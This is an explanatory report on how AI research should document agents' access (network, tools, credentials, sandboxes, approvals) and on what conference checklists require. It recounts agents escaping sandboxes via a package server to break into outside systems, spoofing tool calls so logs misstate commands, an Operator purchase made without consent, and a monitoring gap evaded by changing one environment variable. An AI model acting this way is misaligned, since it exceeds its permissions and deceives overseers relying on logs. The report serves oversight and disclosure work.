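# Reporting the access given to AI models in research, and whether published risk discussions change practice

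## What is an access decision, and what kinds of published report describe one?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, sees the result, and chooses again until something stops it. It can act only through what its surroundings provide, so researchers must decide beforehand what it can reach and do. Each of these choices is an access decision. Researchers may publish these decisions, and they may also write about the harm their work could cause or about an agent that did something nobody wanted. These are three different kinds of writing, though they can all be called "disclosure".

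Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) from nothing, and it had to be good enough to build the core of the Linux operating system. The settings were these:

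| Choice | Setting in the compiler experiment |
|---|---|
| Web access | None at any point |
| Code execution | Yes, with each agent in its own container, a walled-off environment on a host machine |
| Tools | Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), version control, test suites, and later an existing compiler to compare against |
| Credentials (keys or passwords that let a program act under an account) | No mention of any; agents could send code to one shared repository |
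| Run time | No fixed limit; nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000 |
| Parallel copies | 16 |
| Human approval | None for individual actions |
| Safeguards | No mention of any change to the model's usual refusals or filters |

The risk of one access setting depends on the others. An agent that acts without waiting for approval is much less worrying in a container with no outside network connection. Carlini turned off Claude Code's requests for human approval, using an option with "dangerously" in its name, and told readers to run such a loop in a container, not on their own machine.

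Carlini, however, mentions that the agents were offline to show that this was a "clean-room" job, written without outside help, and doesn't give caution as the reason. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) imposes the same limit because a model with a browser could look up published solutions instead of working them out. So a tight limit in a paper doesn't prove that its authors were thinking about safety.

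### Harness, sandbox, permission

The harness is the software around the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) includes prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules in the harness, and excludes the model's weights, its training data and whatever the agent is working on. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same layer as the software that assembles the model's input text, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs, and determines when to retry, escalate or stop. Some authors call the harness a scaffold, and a few use that word only for the part they build before the run. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because harnesses reassemble that part while the agent works. Carlini's harness was little more than a script that restarted Claude whenever it finished, plus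 a rule for claiming tasks so that two agents did not take the same one.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's code and actions away from other systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses. OpenAI published the post after its models had got out of such an environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blocking network access unless a task needs one named address, and also capping run time, processor use, memory, disk and the number of processes.

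Tool permissions are rules about what the agent may do within those limits without asking. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into tiers. Reading and searching carry little risk. Editing and testing belong in an isolated workspace. Actions with wider effects, such as accessing the network, using credentials, publishing software or deleting files, should wait for a person's approval. Similar rules work outside programming. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent searches and reads web pages freely but needs its user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form.

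Gertler's team object to reporting sandbox and permissions together as one "security layer", because either can fail while the other holds. A perfectly isolated agent can still destroy everything in its own workspace, and approval rules can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Carlini's experiment included a harmless example of a destructive act inside an intact sandbox, when one agent accidentally ran a command that killed the shell it was running in and so ended its own loop.

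Read-only web access means that an agent may fetch pages but may not post or change anything. Web engineers similarly call a request "safe" if it does not alter the state of the server, as Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains. The server can still log the visit, so some information leaves the sandbox, including at least the address the agent requested. Read-only access largely keeps the agent from harming websites, but the larger worry is malicious content on the pages it reads, which this restriction does not block. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists prompt injection, in which a malicious page feeds instructions to the agent reading it, among the risks of search access.

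In tests with reduced safeguards, researchers switch off refusals, filters or classifiers (programs that screen what a model is asked and what it produces) to measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it tested hacking skill without its production classifiers to see the full extent of the ability. The sandbox is supposed to stay in place during such a test, and it matters more than usual because the researchers have removed other safeguards that might have stopped the model.

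### Why access and capability set the risk together

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the relation in one line:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

The plus signs mean combination, not addition, and the arrow does not mean that harm will follow. Two copies of one model can carry quite different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other talks to users and operates tools. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without its user's consent after being told only to find the cheapest option. If the model had been unable to check out, the mistake would have cost nothing. Cutting access is appealing largely because it doesn't require changing the model, but researchers rarely cut it to zero. Even a model that only writes text has some influence if people act on what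 it writes.

The same access can let one model do more than another. Many programming tasks require an agent to install software packages, and a research team can provide these from an internal server instead of opening the internet. A model that can only request packages will get nothing else from the server, but one that can find unknown flaws in the server's software may get through to whatever the server can reach. OpenAI had given its agents a server of this kind, and in 2026 some of them used it to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that its controls had followed its understanding of the threat at the time, and that some turned out to need strengthening in light of what the models could do.

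Weak models can still cause damage. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that its limits date from a preliminary run in which the smallest model got stuck in a loop and filled the disk. A cap on resources addresses that kind of clumsiness, but a model skilled at hacking requires safeguards that are much harder to build. Readers therefore learn little from "the agent had web access" unless they also know which model had it, and a permission that did no harm in last year's paper may be a poor choice for this year's model.

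### Access record, risk discussion, incident report

The following sentences all come from an imaginary study in which a university team tests whether an agent can answer questions about medicines from public web pages.

- **Access record:** "Each agent ran for at most two hours in a container that could fetch pages from four health sites and could not post anything, and one of us read the logs every evening."
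- **Risk discussion:** "People could use agents of this kind to write false medical advice in bulk, and patients might act on it."
- **Incident report:** "On 9 March an agent got round the filter, opened an account on a patients' forum and asked its question there; we stopped the run after forty minutes and told the forum's owners."

The accuracy of the access record doesn't depend on whether the team considered harm. The team could have written the risk discussion without running any agents, and readers couldn't work out the study's settings from it. The incident report covers one run on one day, but it also corrects the access record, which described the agent's intended access rather than its actual access. That difference is one reason Gertler and colleagues want researchers to record the settings in force during a run as well as those of the released product.

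An access record can appear in the body of a paper. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* has a subsection on its set-up, in which agents get six fixed tools, can execute code, cannot reach the internet, and stop after one hour, a million tokens (short chunks of text) or 200 messages. An appendix gives details of the containers and hardware. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, also uses an appendix to explain that its agents work with imitation email, scheduling and customer-record systems. These systems log every request themselves, so the record does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Code repositories can also hold part of the record, and the history of Carlini's shows the agents claiming tasks. Companies can also put access records in a post on their website or in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe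 its tests, risks and safeguards.

Risk discussions also appear in system cards, in impact statements (sections on possible benefits and harms that some conferences have asked authors to write), and in less formal places. Carlini ends the compiler post with one, admitting unease about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked. An incident report may be a company post, like OpenAI's, or a filing to an authority, which the public may never see. Gertler and colleagues count California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, among the laws with transparency or reporting provisions.

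### Why publish the access at all

One reason to report access is that other people cannot repeat a result without knowing what access the model had. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark score belongs to the model and harness together, although it is usually credited to the model alone. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the test had fifty tasks, so the scores represent one task solved and six, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. Still, someone who knew only the model's name would not know which score to expect. Time limits matter too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* doubled the one-hour limit of the benchmark it borrowed, because the shorter limit cut off the slowest models more than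 the rest and would have skewed the comparison between model sizes.

Publication also lets outsiders judge the choices. The programmer who blogs as antirez went through Carlini's set-up and approved of keeping the agents away from the internet and from other compilers' source code. He was less impressed by the near-total lack of steering, and wondered why the agents had no documentation on the processor's instructions. His complaints were about the experiment's design, but a reader more concerned with safety could use the same disclosed facts to ask about the missing approvals. After a failure, the record would establish which controls were in force, though Gertler and colleagues concede that it would not have prevented the failure. They also acknowledge that vendors may regard the design of a harness as proprietary, but reply that public disclosure need not include source code or private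 prompts.

The remaining reason is that later researchers can copy good practice. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests that early-career researchers might naturally imitate more experienced colleagues, and asks senior staff to set the example. That is a plausible guess about colleagues in a laboratory, but strangers may not imitate what they read in a methods section. They do sometimes reuse what they can download. The vulnerability study, for example, built its container from the benchmark's own reference version for comparability. This kind of reuse copies careless settings as well as careful ones.

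### What "changing practice" could mean

Suppose the imaginary team publishes its study, including the forum incident, and someone later claims that the study changed practice. The claim could mean that later papers mention agents posting on forums, though the agents in those studies have the same access as before. It could mean that the team changed its own methods, perhaps by replacing the live web with stored copies of pages. Or it could mean that an unconnected laboratory changed its methods after reading the paper.

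A change is substantive only if it alters methods or procedures. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute was worried about superficial changes in 2020, when it warned that impact statements could become one more "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to think about impact before starting a project and let the answers guide their methods, instead of writing them afterwards.

Some substantive changes are better evidence than others that publishing had an effect. A team whose agent has had uncontrolled access to a patients' forum will probably tighten its filter whether or not it publishes what happened. A change by another, unconnected team is stronger evidence, provided that team learned of the danger from the publication and not from an incident of its own. Even then, it may have had another motive, since many researchers would block web access anyway to stop their agents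 from looking up the answers.

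## What should a paper say about the access it gave a model?

A good access record lets an outsider rebuild the agent's environment and work out what the agent could have reached if it had misbehaved. The sample record from the imaginary medicines study is nearly enough to rebuild the environment. It is much less useful for judging the danger, because it leaves out whether the machine held any passwords and whether anyone had checked that the filter worked. Ten items would cover both purposes.

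1. Model version and safeguards. Authors should give the exact version and, where several models worked together, which one did what. They should also state whether they left the usual refusals, filters and classifiers on. In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, as Gertler and colleagues relate, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could drop more than 100-fold in a product harness with the product's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's input). That is one company's figure from one evaluation, but with a gap that large, a stripped-down research set-up may be a poor guide to the product.

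2. Tools. Readers need the list of tools that the team switched on. A remark that the harness supports some tool protocol doesn't identify a single available action. Versions matter as well, because a supplier can alter a tool after a team has vetted it, and the harness may go on trusting it.

3. Code execution and user rights. Could the agent run code it had written, in what kind of container or virtual machine, and as an ordinary user or as root (the administrator account)? Code with root rights in a badly configured container has more ways to loosen its own confinement.

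4. Network rules, phase by phase. "The experiment ran offline" can be true even if the network was wide open an hour earlier, while the agent installed software and fetched data. Authors should give the permitted addresses, any exceptions such as an internal package server, and the mechanism that enforces the rule.

5. Credentials and data in reach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want developers to limit an agent's keys, data and computing power to what its task requires. They single out computing power because an agent with spare capacity could keep itself running without anyone knowing. The item should include whatever the agent could have found for itself, such as a key in a forgotten configuration file, along with what the team gave it on purpose.

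6. Limits on time, money and copies. These should be caps. "Each run cost about $10" describes past spending and puts no limit on the next run. The number of copies matters because copies can repeat one mistake many times over, and may share files or messages.

7. Human approval. Which actions had to wait for a person, and did a person actually answer? A script that approves everything can leave the same line in a log as a careful reader.

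8. Logging. Authors should state what the harness recorded, whether the agent could alter the record, and who read it. Saved logs also let other people find what the original team missed. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, went back over public data from a tool-safety test called GAP and found forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe.

9. How the team tested the boundary. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes a company really uses, attacking supporting services such as package proxies, and timing how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. A small university team can at least request an outside page from within the container and confirm that the request fails.

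10. Departures. Anything the agent did outside its limits belongs here. If the answer is "none found", authors should explain how they looked, since one researcher skimming ten transcripts and a monitor reading all of them could both end with those words. Silence is worth even less. Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score.

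The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly treats isolating the tools a model can call, the host machine it might break out onto, and the network it might reach as separate matters in its August 2025 sandboxing guidance. Readers therefore can't tell from "the agent ran in a sandbox" which of these were isolated.

### What the published formats ask for

Several groups have proposed "cards", structured forms that authors publish with a model or a result. Two have almost the same name. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) set out a short form for evaluation results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a larger system that gathers results from many sources and flags missing information. Masters and colleagues propose rollout cards, which preserve the runs themselves (a rollout is one complete episode of an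 agent working in an environment). Gertler's team propose a harness specification with a core of mandatory fields.

The table compares these formats with the ten items. A dash means that the format's main description does not mention the item. Rollout cards and Evaluation Cards also have longer lists of fields in their appendices.

| Item | Harness specification (Gertler and colleagues) | Rollout cards (Masters and colleagues) | EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | Evaluation Cards (Ghosh and colleagues) |
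|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Version; no separate field for safeguards | General data about the run | Model name and safety scores | Model data; a heading for mitigations |
| Tools | Full list of enabled tools | Tool calls the agent made | – | – |
| Code execution and user rights | Sandbox mechanism and scope | Environment state and actions | – | – |
| Network by phase | Scope, exceptions, changes during the run | – | – | – |
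| Credentials and data | File access; nothing on credentials | Files used and produced | – | – |
| Time, money, copies | Time, resources, parallel work | Timing of each step | – | Maximum output length |
| Human approval | Rules, and what enforces them | – | – | – |
| Logging | Sources of the logs | The core of the format | – | A heading for run logging |
| Boundary test | Declared settings against observed ones | – | Space for outside risk assessments | – |
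| Departures | Changes to the configuration | Failures and cancellations | – | – |

Dhar's and Ghosh's teams wrote so little about access because they were solving a different problem. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers and wanted readers to be able to repeat an evaluation, find its results and challenge them. Their form has fields for the languages and kinds of input a developer tested, and it links each score to a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method. That suits a model that answers questions, but their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, also lists a score of 57.6 on a tool-use benchmark without describing the tools. Authors could put access details in the free-text footnotes, but nothing on the form prompts them to.

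Ghosh and colleagues left some of this out deliberately. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers, then built fields only for items likely to leave a trace in published documents, because forms that require unpublished information put people off. They assign procedural decisions, such as commitments made before a run or fixes halfway through, to other mechanisms such as preregistration. Many access decisions are procedural. In the results they collected, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation. Researchers who don't publish the temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) are unlikely to write up ten items about access by hand. Gertler's team would have software generate the description from the configuration where possible, which would save labour and keep the description current.

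Rollout cards have a different weakness. They show what an agent did, so an agent that had access to a working password but never used it can leave the same trace as an agent with no password. Their strength is that each reported score comes with a "drops manifest", a list of the data that the analysis read, filtered out or merged.

The harness specification comes closest to a full access record. It covers what a vendor released, which parts could change, which settings were in force when a run began, what changed during the run, and the final state. In its hypothetical example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, then switches off the approval rule for that tool. Each edit might look minor, and a snapshot from release day would show none of them. Current software is some way behind this standard. According to the specification's sample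 entry, which draws on Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code does not itself produce any of the records for individual runs. The specification's mandatory fields leave out credentials and attempts to break out.

Gertler and colleagues describe two other formats. Agent Cards, proposed by Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy, document an agent's roles, memory, tools, communication protocols, monitoring and scope of governance. HarnessCard describes a harness once, at publication, and puts permissions and sandboxing into a single governance field. Documents written at release become outdated when somebody changes a tool list or a permission.

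Rules for fair comparison aren't enough by themselves, because giving every model the same access doesn't make that access safe. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends, as one option, running every model in the same specified harness. A team could follow that recommendation with either an open network or a closed one.

### A worked example: AutoResearchClaw

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. Its agents search the literature, debate hypotheses, write and run experiment code, repair it when it crashes, and draft the text. A reader can fill in much of the access record from the paper's appendix on the sandbox, with some details from other sections.

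| Item | What Liu and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | GPT-5.3-codex in the main comparison; Claude Code for agents on science topics, with no model named; nothing on refusals or filters |
| Tools | Literature databases, code generation, specialist software for physics, biology and statistics |
| Code execution and user rights | Generated code runs in a Docker container, deleted afterwards, under the host user's identity and not as root; checks look for forbidden functions and modules |
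| Network by phase | Open for installing software and fetching data; closed by firewall rules before the experiment script starts |
| Credentials and data | Three common image datasets, mounted read-only; no list of credentials |
| Time, money, copies | 8 GB of memory; 300–600 seconds by default; at most 2 changes of direction and 10 refinements; about $3–15 a run in model use, with no spending cap |
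| Human approval | Seven modes, from none to a stop at every stage; scripted responses in the experiments |
| Logging | Execution logs and a registry of every number the experiments produced |
| Boundary test | None |
| Departures | Detailed accounts of failed research; nothing on actions outside the limits |

This is much more informative than the word "sandboxed", and authors should report details like the network rule. Liu's team also explain that the rule stops experiment code from sending results out or downloading ready-made ones. They keep the code that reports measurements read-only, so an agent can't improve its score by editing that code.

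A reader still can't tell whether the container could reach any site while the network was open, or only package servers and data archives, and whether code written by the model ran during that phase. The checks forbid Python's usual modules for web requests, so some other component may do the downloading, but the authors don't identify it. The system closes the network with firewall rules applied inside the container. Changing such rules normally takes administrator rights, and the container runs as an ordinary user, so something with more rights presumably sets them. It is unclear whether experiment code could access that component.

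It is even harder to tell where the agents outside the basic set-up run. For complicated experiments, the system passes the coding to an external AI coding agent. On science topics, a specialised agent runs inside Claude Code, which normally needs a connection to a model on a company's servers. Claude Code might run in the closed container with an exception for that connection, or outside the container, and the risks of these two arrangements are quite different. Every agent that calls a paid model also needs a credential, and readers can't tell where the credentials were stored or whether generated code could read them.

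The approvals concern the quality of the research. A person can stop the system at literature screening, experiment design or the final review, but this doesn't show that anyone had to approve a download. Nobody watched the system live during the experiments, according to the paper's ethics appendix. The number of interventions is also uncertain. For CoPilot mode, the results table gives six and the text gives 19, perhaps because the second figure includes extra pauses triggered by the system's uncertainty.

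Liu's team traced 11 of 13 invalid runs to a single drafting stage and counted the misplaced abstracts and duplicated figures in 20 manuscripts, but they give no count of experiment scripts that tried to use the network after it closed. They could have reported something similar with little extra work, because their code checks already sort violations into errors, which block the code, and warnings. Nothing here suggests that an agent got out, but readers have no basis for concluding that none did.

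### Stated access and actual access

Even if Liu and colleagues had filled every gap, their record would describe the access they meant to give, which may differ from the access the model had. A setting can be wrong from the start, as when Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines turned out in 2026 to have live internet access. A correct setting can also fail under attack, as the package server did when OpenAI's agents used it to get out.

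Monitoring can have gaps that the developer doesn't know about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. As Charnock and colleagues recount, the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one environment variable (a named setting that programs read) removed the label. The system also missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests behind the Hugging Face incident. Even coverage close to 100% is not reassuring if the unmonitored traffic includes the most dangerous work.

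Logs are imperfect evidence of the access a model actually had. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated that incident, they estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or sessions had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had spoofed tool calls, so that the command in the log differed from the one that ran. Gertler and colleagues add that the spoofing was small in scale and that the investigators did not establish that any agent had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording changes where they take effect, storing the entries where the agent can't write, comparing them with independently observed settings, and stating which parts nobody could observe. For an ordinary paper, this could be as simple as two columns, one for the intended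 setting and one for what a test from inside the container found.

A sentence in the prompt such as "you have no internet access" can't go in either column. The model reads it as text, but the harness carries out the model's actions and the operating system sends any request the network allows, regardless of that sentence. Gertler and colleagues put standing instructions under "operational knowledge" for this reason, and write that they are "not an enforced permission rule". The model may ignore the sentence, or install a package that makes its own connection. If the network is open by mistake, the sentence is also false and could do harm, because an agent acting as if it were in a closed simulation might treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

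Prompts affect behaviour, so a paper should report their wording. OpenAI measured its 100-fold drop with the product's system prompt in place, but the harness changed at the same time, so how much the prompt contributed is unknown. A tendency that has become a hundred times rarer can still appear when a company runs enough agents, so the paper should describe the prompt as an influence on the model, not as a limit on its access.

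A sandboxed agent may be able to learn about its surroundings even if it can't get out, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested what one could learn. An agent with a command line can generally look up the machine's name, attached folders and environment variables without breaking any rule. These may reveal who is running the test, or include a key left there by mistake. A team that only checks whether outgoing requests fail will miss this, so the entry on credentials and data should come from a search inside the container.

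### Can a record reveal too much?

An access record partly describes a company's defences. If a company publishes the version of its package proxy, the addresses its firewall lets through and the list of agents that run without a sandbox, an attacker has less work to do. METR called the environment variable flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an early description would have supplied that knowledge. Describing methods can also help attackers, since the full log of a hacking test may contain a working attack, and a precise account of how agents spoofed their tool calls would help anyone trying to fool a monitor. Charnock and colleagues accept that detailed reports are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities and proprietary information, and that this may make developers less willing to take part.

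The objection is strong for exact versions, addresses, monitoring rules and raw transcripts, but weak for most of the ten items when they are stated plainly. An attacker gains almost nothing from "ordinary user, no network during the experiment, no credentials, two-hour cap", and a university team that deletes its container after each run may have nothing left to attack. Authors can therefore publish the category and withhold the details, provided they mark the omission. In Masters and colleagues' scheme, a rollout card lists the omitted fields or rows, gives the reason, and labels what remains as a full trace, a redacted trace, a gated trace with restricted access, a derived view, or metadata only. Gertler's team suggest publishing hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, while the developer keeps the files for authorised checkers.

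Readers who see only categories have to trust the authors, so Charnock's team want somebody independent to see the details. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. They could test the sandboxes, check whether each agent's permissions and credentials fit its task, and review how the company grants increases in access. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, so the public would get more than categories. The company could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

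The precedents are METR's three weeks at Anthropic and its six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research. They show that such access can uncover flaws nobody had disclosed, but what investigators can examine and publish depends on the terms. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's wider report on risks at several companies, which included the Anthropic findings, left out some context without marking each omission. Some arrangements that Charnock and colleagues discuss would include an exit clause letting a company block the findings, so the public would know only that a review had taken place.

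Cost is the other obstacle. In the OpenAI investigation, the AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 in API credits, and few organisations have the skills for this work. The proposal is for frontier developers, and a university group writing a benchmark paper will not have evaluators working alongside it. The group could still offer reviewers an access-controlled copy of its configuration and logs, though this would help only if the reviewers had time to read them.

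## What do conferences and journals ask authors to report?

Reviewers usually see only what conference organisers or journal editors tell authors to submit. In machine learning, conferences matter most, and three of the largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for conferences on language processing, and USENIX Security is a major conference on computer security.

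A paper about an agent that had live web access and could run code it had written can serve as a test of all the venues' rules. At the first four venues, the 2026 checklists and author instructions contain no direct question about what a model could access. More general questions should still prompt authors to report some of this access, mainly because it can affect a result and much less because it can do harm.

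### From impact statement to checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS started requiring a broader-impact statement in every paper. It also introduced ethics review, in which people with relevant expertise examined papers that had worried the ordinary reviewers. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section called "broader impacts", but should still consider possible harm to society and may discuss it anywhere in the paper.

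The NeurIPS checklist now has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in one or two sentences. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is based largely on the 2021 version of the NeurIPS checklist and also draws on two earlier checklists for language research.

The questions about harm on both lists are mostly about how other people might later use the work. NeurIPS gives disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples, and ACL Rolling Review adds the environmental impact of training huge models. Authors would answer these questions by discussing risks, so they wouldn't report the access given to the model in the test case.

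### What the rules would bring out

The questions about reproducibility come closest to covering the test case. Question 4 of the NeurIPS checklist is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results "to the extent that it affects the main claims". Question 6 covers the training and test details "necessary to understand the results". A benchmark score means something different if the agent could look up the answers or run code, so honest authors ought to report web access and code execution here. Under question 5, authors who share code should include "the exact command and environment needed to run", which might reveal the container's network settings.

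The limit in question 4 lets authors leave out much of what a reader concerned with safety needs. If the agent could post to websites as well as read them, or could reach a forgotten password, but neither affected the score, the authors could omit this and still truthfully answer "yes". Question 8, on computing resources, has a similar gap. It asks authors to report how long their experiments ran and whether the project used more computing power than the paper shows, but not the caps on a run.

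The other machine-learning venues ask the same kind of question, often in a weaker form. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to describe the experimental set-up, and its guidance covers tuning and data preparation. ICLR's 2026 author guide recommended a reproducibility statement but did not require one. For 2026, ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers reproducibility when deciding on papers. Its separate Call for Papers, rather than its author instructions, covers impact statements and the use of generative AI.

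### Safeguards and declarations of AI use

Question 11 on the NeurIPS checklist, "Safeguards", covers only the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The suggested measures are usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters for whatever the authors publish. A team that gave an agent access to the web but released no model or dataset could therefore answer "N/A", even if it used a sandbox to contain the agent.

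Question 16, the declaration of LLM use, applies where a language model is an "important, original, or non-standard component of the core methods". The agent in the test case is the paper's subject, so it clearly qualifies, and the authors must describe how they used it. "We tested an agent that answers questions by searching the web" would probably be enough. It happens to mention web access but leaves out whether the agent could also post, log in or install software.

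A paper might not mention a second agent, the programming agent used to build its experiments. Many teams now use these agents, which may have an open network connection and the user's own passwords. The NeurIPS handbook exempts "basic code assistance" from disclosure, so authors have to decide for themselves whether an agent that wrote and ran most of their code was giving basic assistance. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to show where a paper's ideas came from, but a programming agent with a working password can do damage even if it contributed no original ideas.

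ACL Rolling Review asks more broadly about the use of AI assistants in "research, coding, or writing". Authors who used one should describe that use, though a line in the form can be enough. In January 2023, *Nature*'s editors told researchers to document any use of such tools in the methods or acknowledgements. Neither rule tells authors to describe the access they gave these tools.

ICLR has changed its rule the most. For 2026, it required a section on LLM use only if the model's part in the ideas or the writing was so large that it "could be regarded as a contributor". For 2027, with papers due in September 2026, it requires an AI-use statement in every paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use in some tasks, such as implementing methods, designing experiments and interpreting results, and only advises them to disclose it in others.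 The advisory list includes "create or edit software code" and "sourcing/searching for information". An agent is most likely to need code execution and web access for these two tasks. Even a complete statement would describe only the work the AI did, not the access it had, so two teams could submit the same statement although one ran the AI in an offline container and the other ran it on a laptop logged in to all of a researcher's accounts.

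### Harm done during the research

Decisions about AI models' access seem to belong in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics section on potential harm caused by the research process, which has two headings, human participants and data. The first requires researchers to pay people fairly and follow the usual approval procedures, including for interactions "between a technical system and human participants". If an agent opened an account on a patients' forum and asked a question there, as in the imaginary medicines study, the people who replied might count as participants, though the researchers could object that they had never recruited anyone. An agent that overloaded a website or broke into a server would fit neither heading unless it also mishandled personal data.

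Under the Code, researchers should also consider whether applications could open security holes or cause serious accidents "when deployed in real world environments". An experiment isn't normally a deployment, but an agent on the live web is in the real world even during an experiment. Authors use Question 9 of the checklist to confirm that they followed the Code, so a team that read "deployed" narrowly could confirm this in good faith without thinking about its sandbox.

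NeurIPS is more explicit with its reviewers. It warns them that submitted code is untrusted and recommends running it in a Docker container, in a virtual machine, or on a cloud machine cut off from the network. Code that an agent writes during an experiment is no more trustworthy than code from a stranger, and usually nobody has read it before it runs. Authors don't have to report whether they took the same precautions.

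A new test of agents would naturally be submitted to the NeurIPS track for Evaluations and Datasets. The track's 2026 call requires authors to submit code when their main contribution is executable, such as an evaluation environment. Reviewers can therefore check in the configuration whether the default container has a network connection, but they may still not know which settings produced the published scores. For benchmark papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether another team could re-run the benchmark, and the mandatory checks concern anonymity, code and data. It groups studies of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) with user studies, and the mandatory checks for these are institutional approval and fair pay for participants.

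*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that every dataset in the track must now come with machine-readable information on its limitations, possible biases and intended use. A benchmark that consists only of an evaluation environment is exempt because it introduces no new data, according to NeurIPS's answers to authors' questions (2026). So a team that publishes 500 medical questions has to document their intended use in this format, but a team that publishes software for sending agents onto the live web to answer existing questions does not. Extending the current form to environments wouldn't help much, since its fields describe data.

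### The security conferences

Of these rules, USENIX Security's for 2026 was the most likely to make the authors in the test case mention web access. In its call for papers, USENIX wrote that "All papers MUST have a discussion of research ethics". The discussion had to be in a separate appendix, and USENIX said it would reject without review any paper that broke the rule. For final versions, it asked for a stakeholder-based analysis, in which authors identify the people and organisations their work could affect and consider how. Authors could use another approach if they justified it.

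*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written to help with this requirement, explains that the process of doing research can itself cause harm, for instance by disrupting services or exposing sensitive information. The NeurIPS Code doesn't make this point. In the test case, the owners of the websites that the agent visited are obvious stakeholders, and it would be hard to write about them without saying that the agent could reach their sites. Authors could still leave out details such as which addresses the firewall allowed or whether the agent ran as an administrator.

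ACM CCS, another security conference, has adopted the same policy in its 2026 template. It also warns authors that approval from an institution's ethics board isn't always enough to show that they behaved ethically. The warning applies well to agent research, because these boards mainly protect human subjects and may never see a study that officially has no human subjects.

USENIX Security no longer requires an ethics appendix. The first change that USENIX (2026) lists in its call for the 2027 conference is "Ethics appendix is no longer mandatory", so a paper is no longer incomplete just because it lacks one. This does not allow authors to ignore ethics. The USENIX guidelines for 2025 already required authors to consider ethics thoroughly, but not to follow the guidelines document exactly.

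The table gives the result for each rule, on the assumption that authors answer honestly but volunteer nothing extra.

| Rule | Closest requirement | What the authors in the test case would report |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, questions 4–6 | Information needed to reproduce and understand the results | Web access and code execution, if they affected the results |
| NeurIPS checklist, question 11 | Safeguards for "release of data or models" | Nothing, unless they release something risky |
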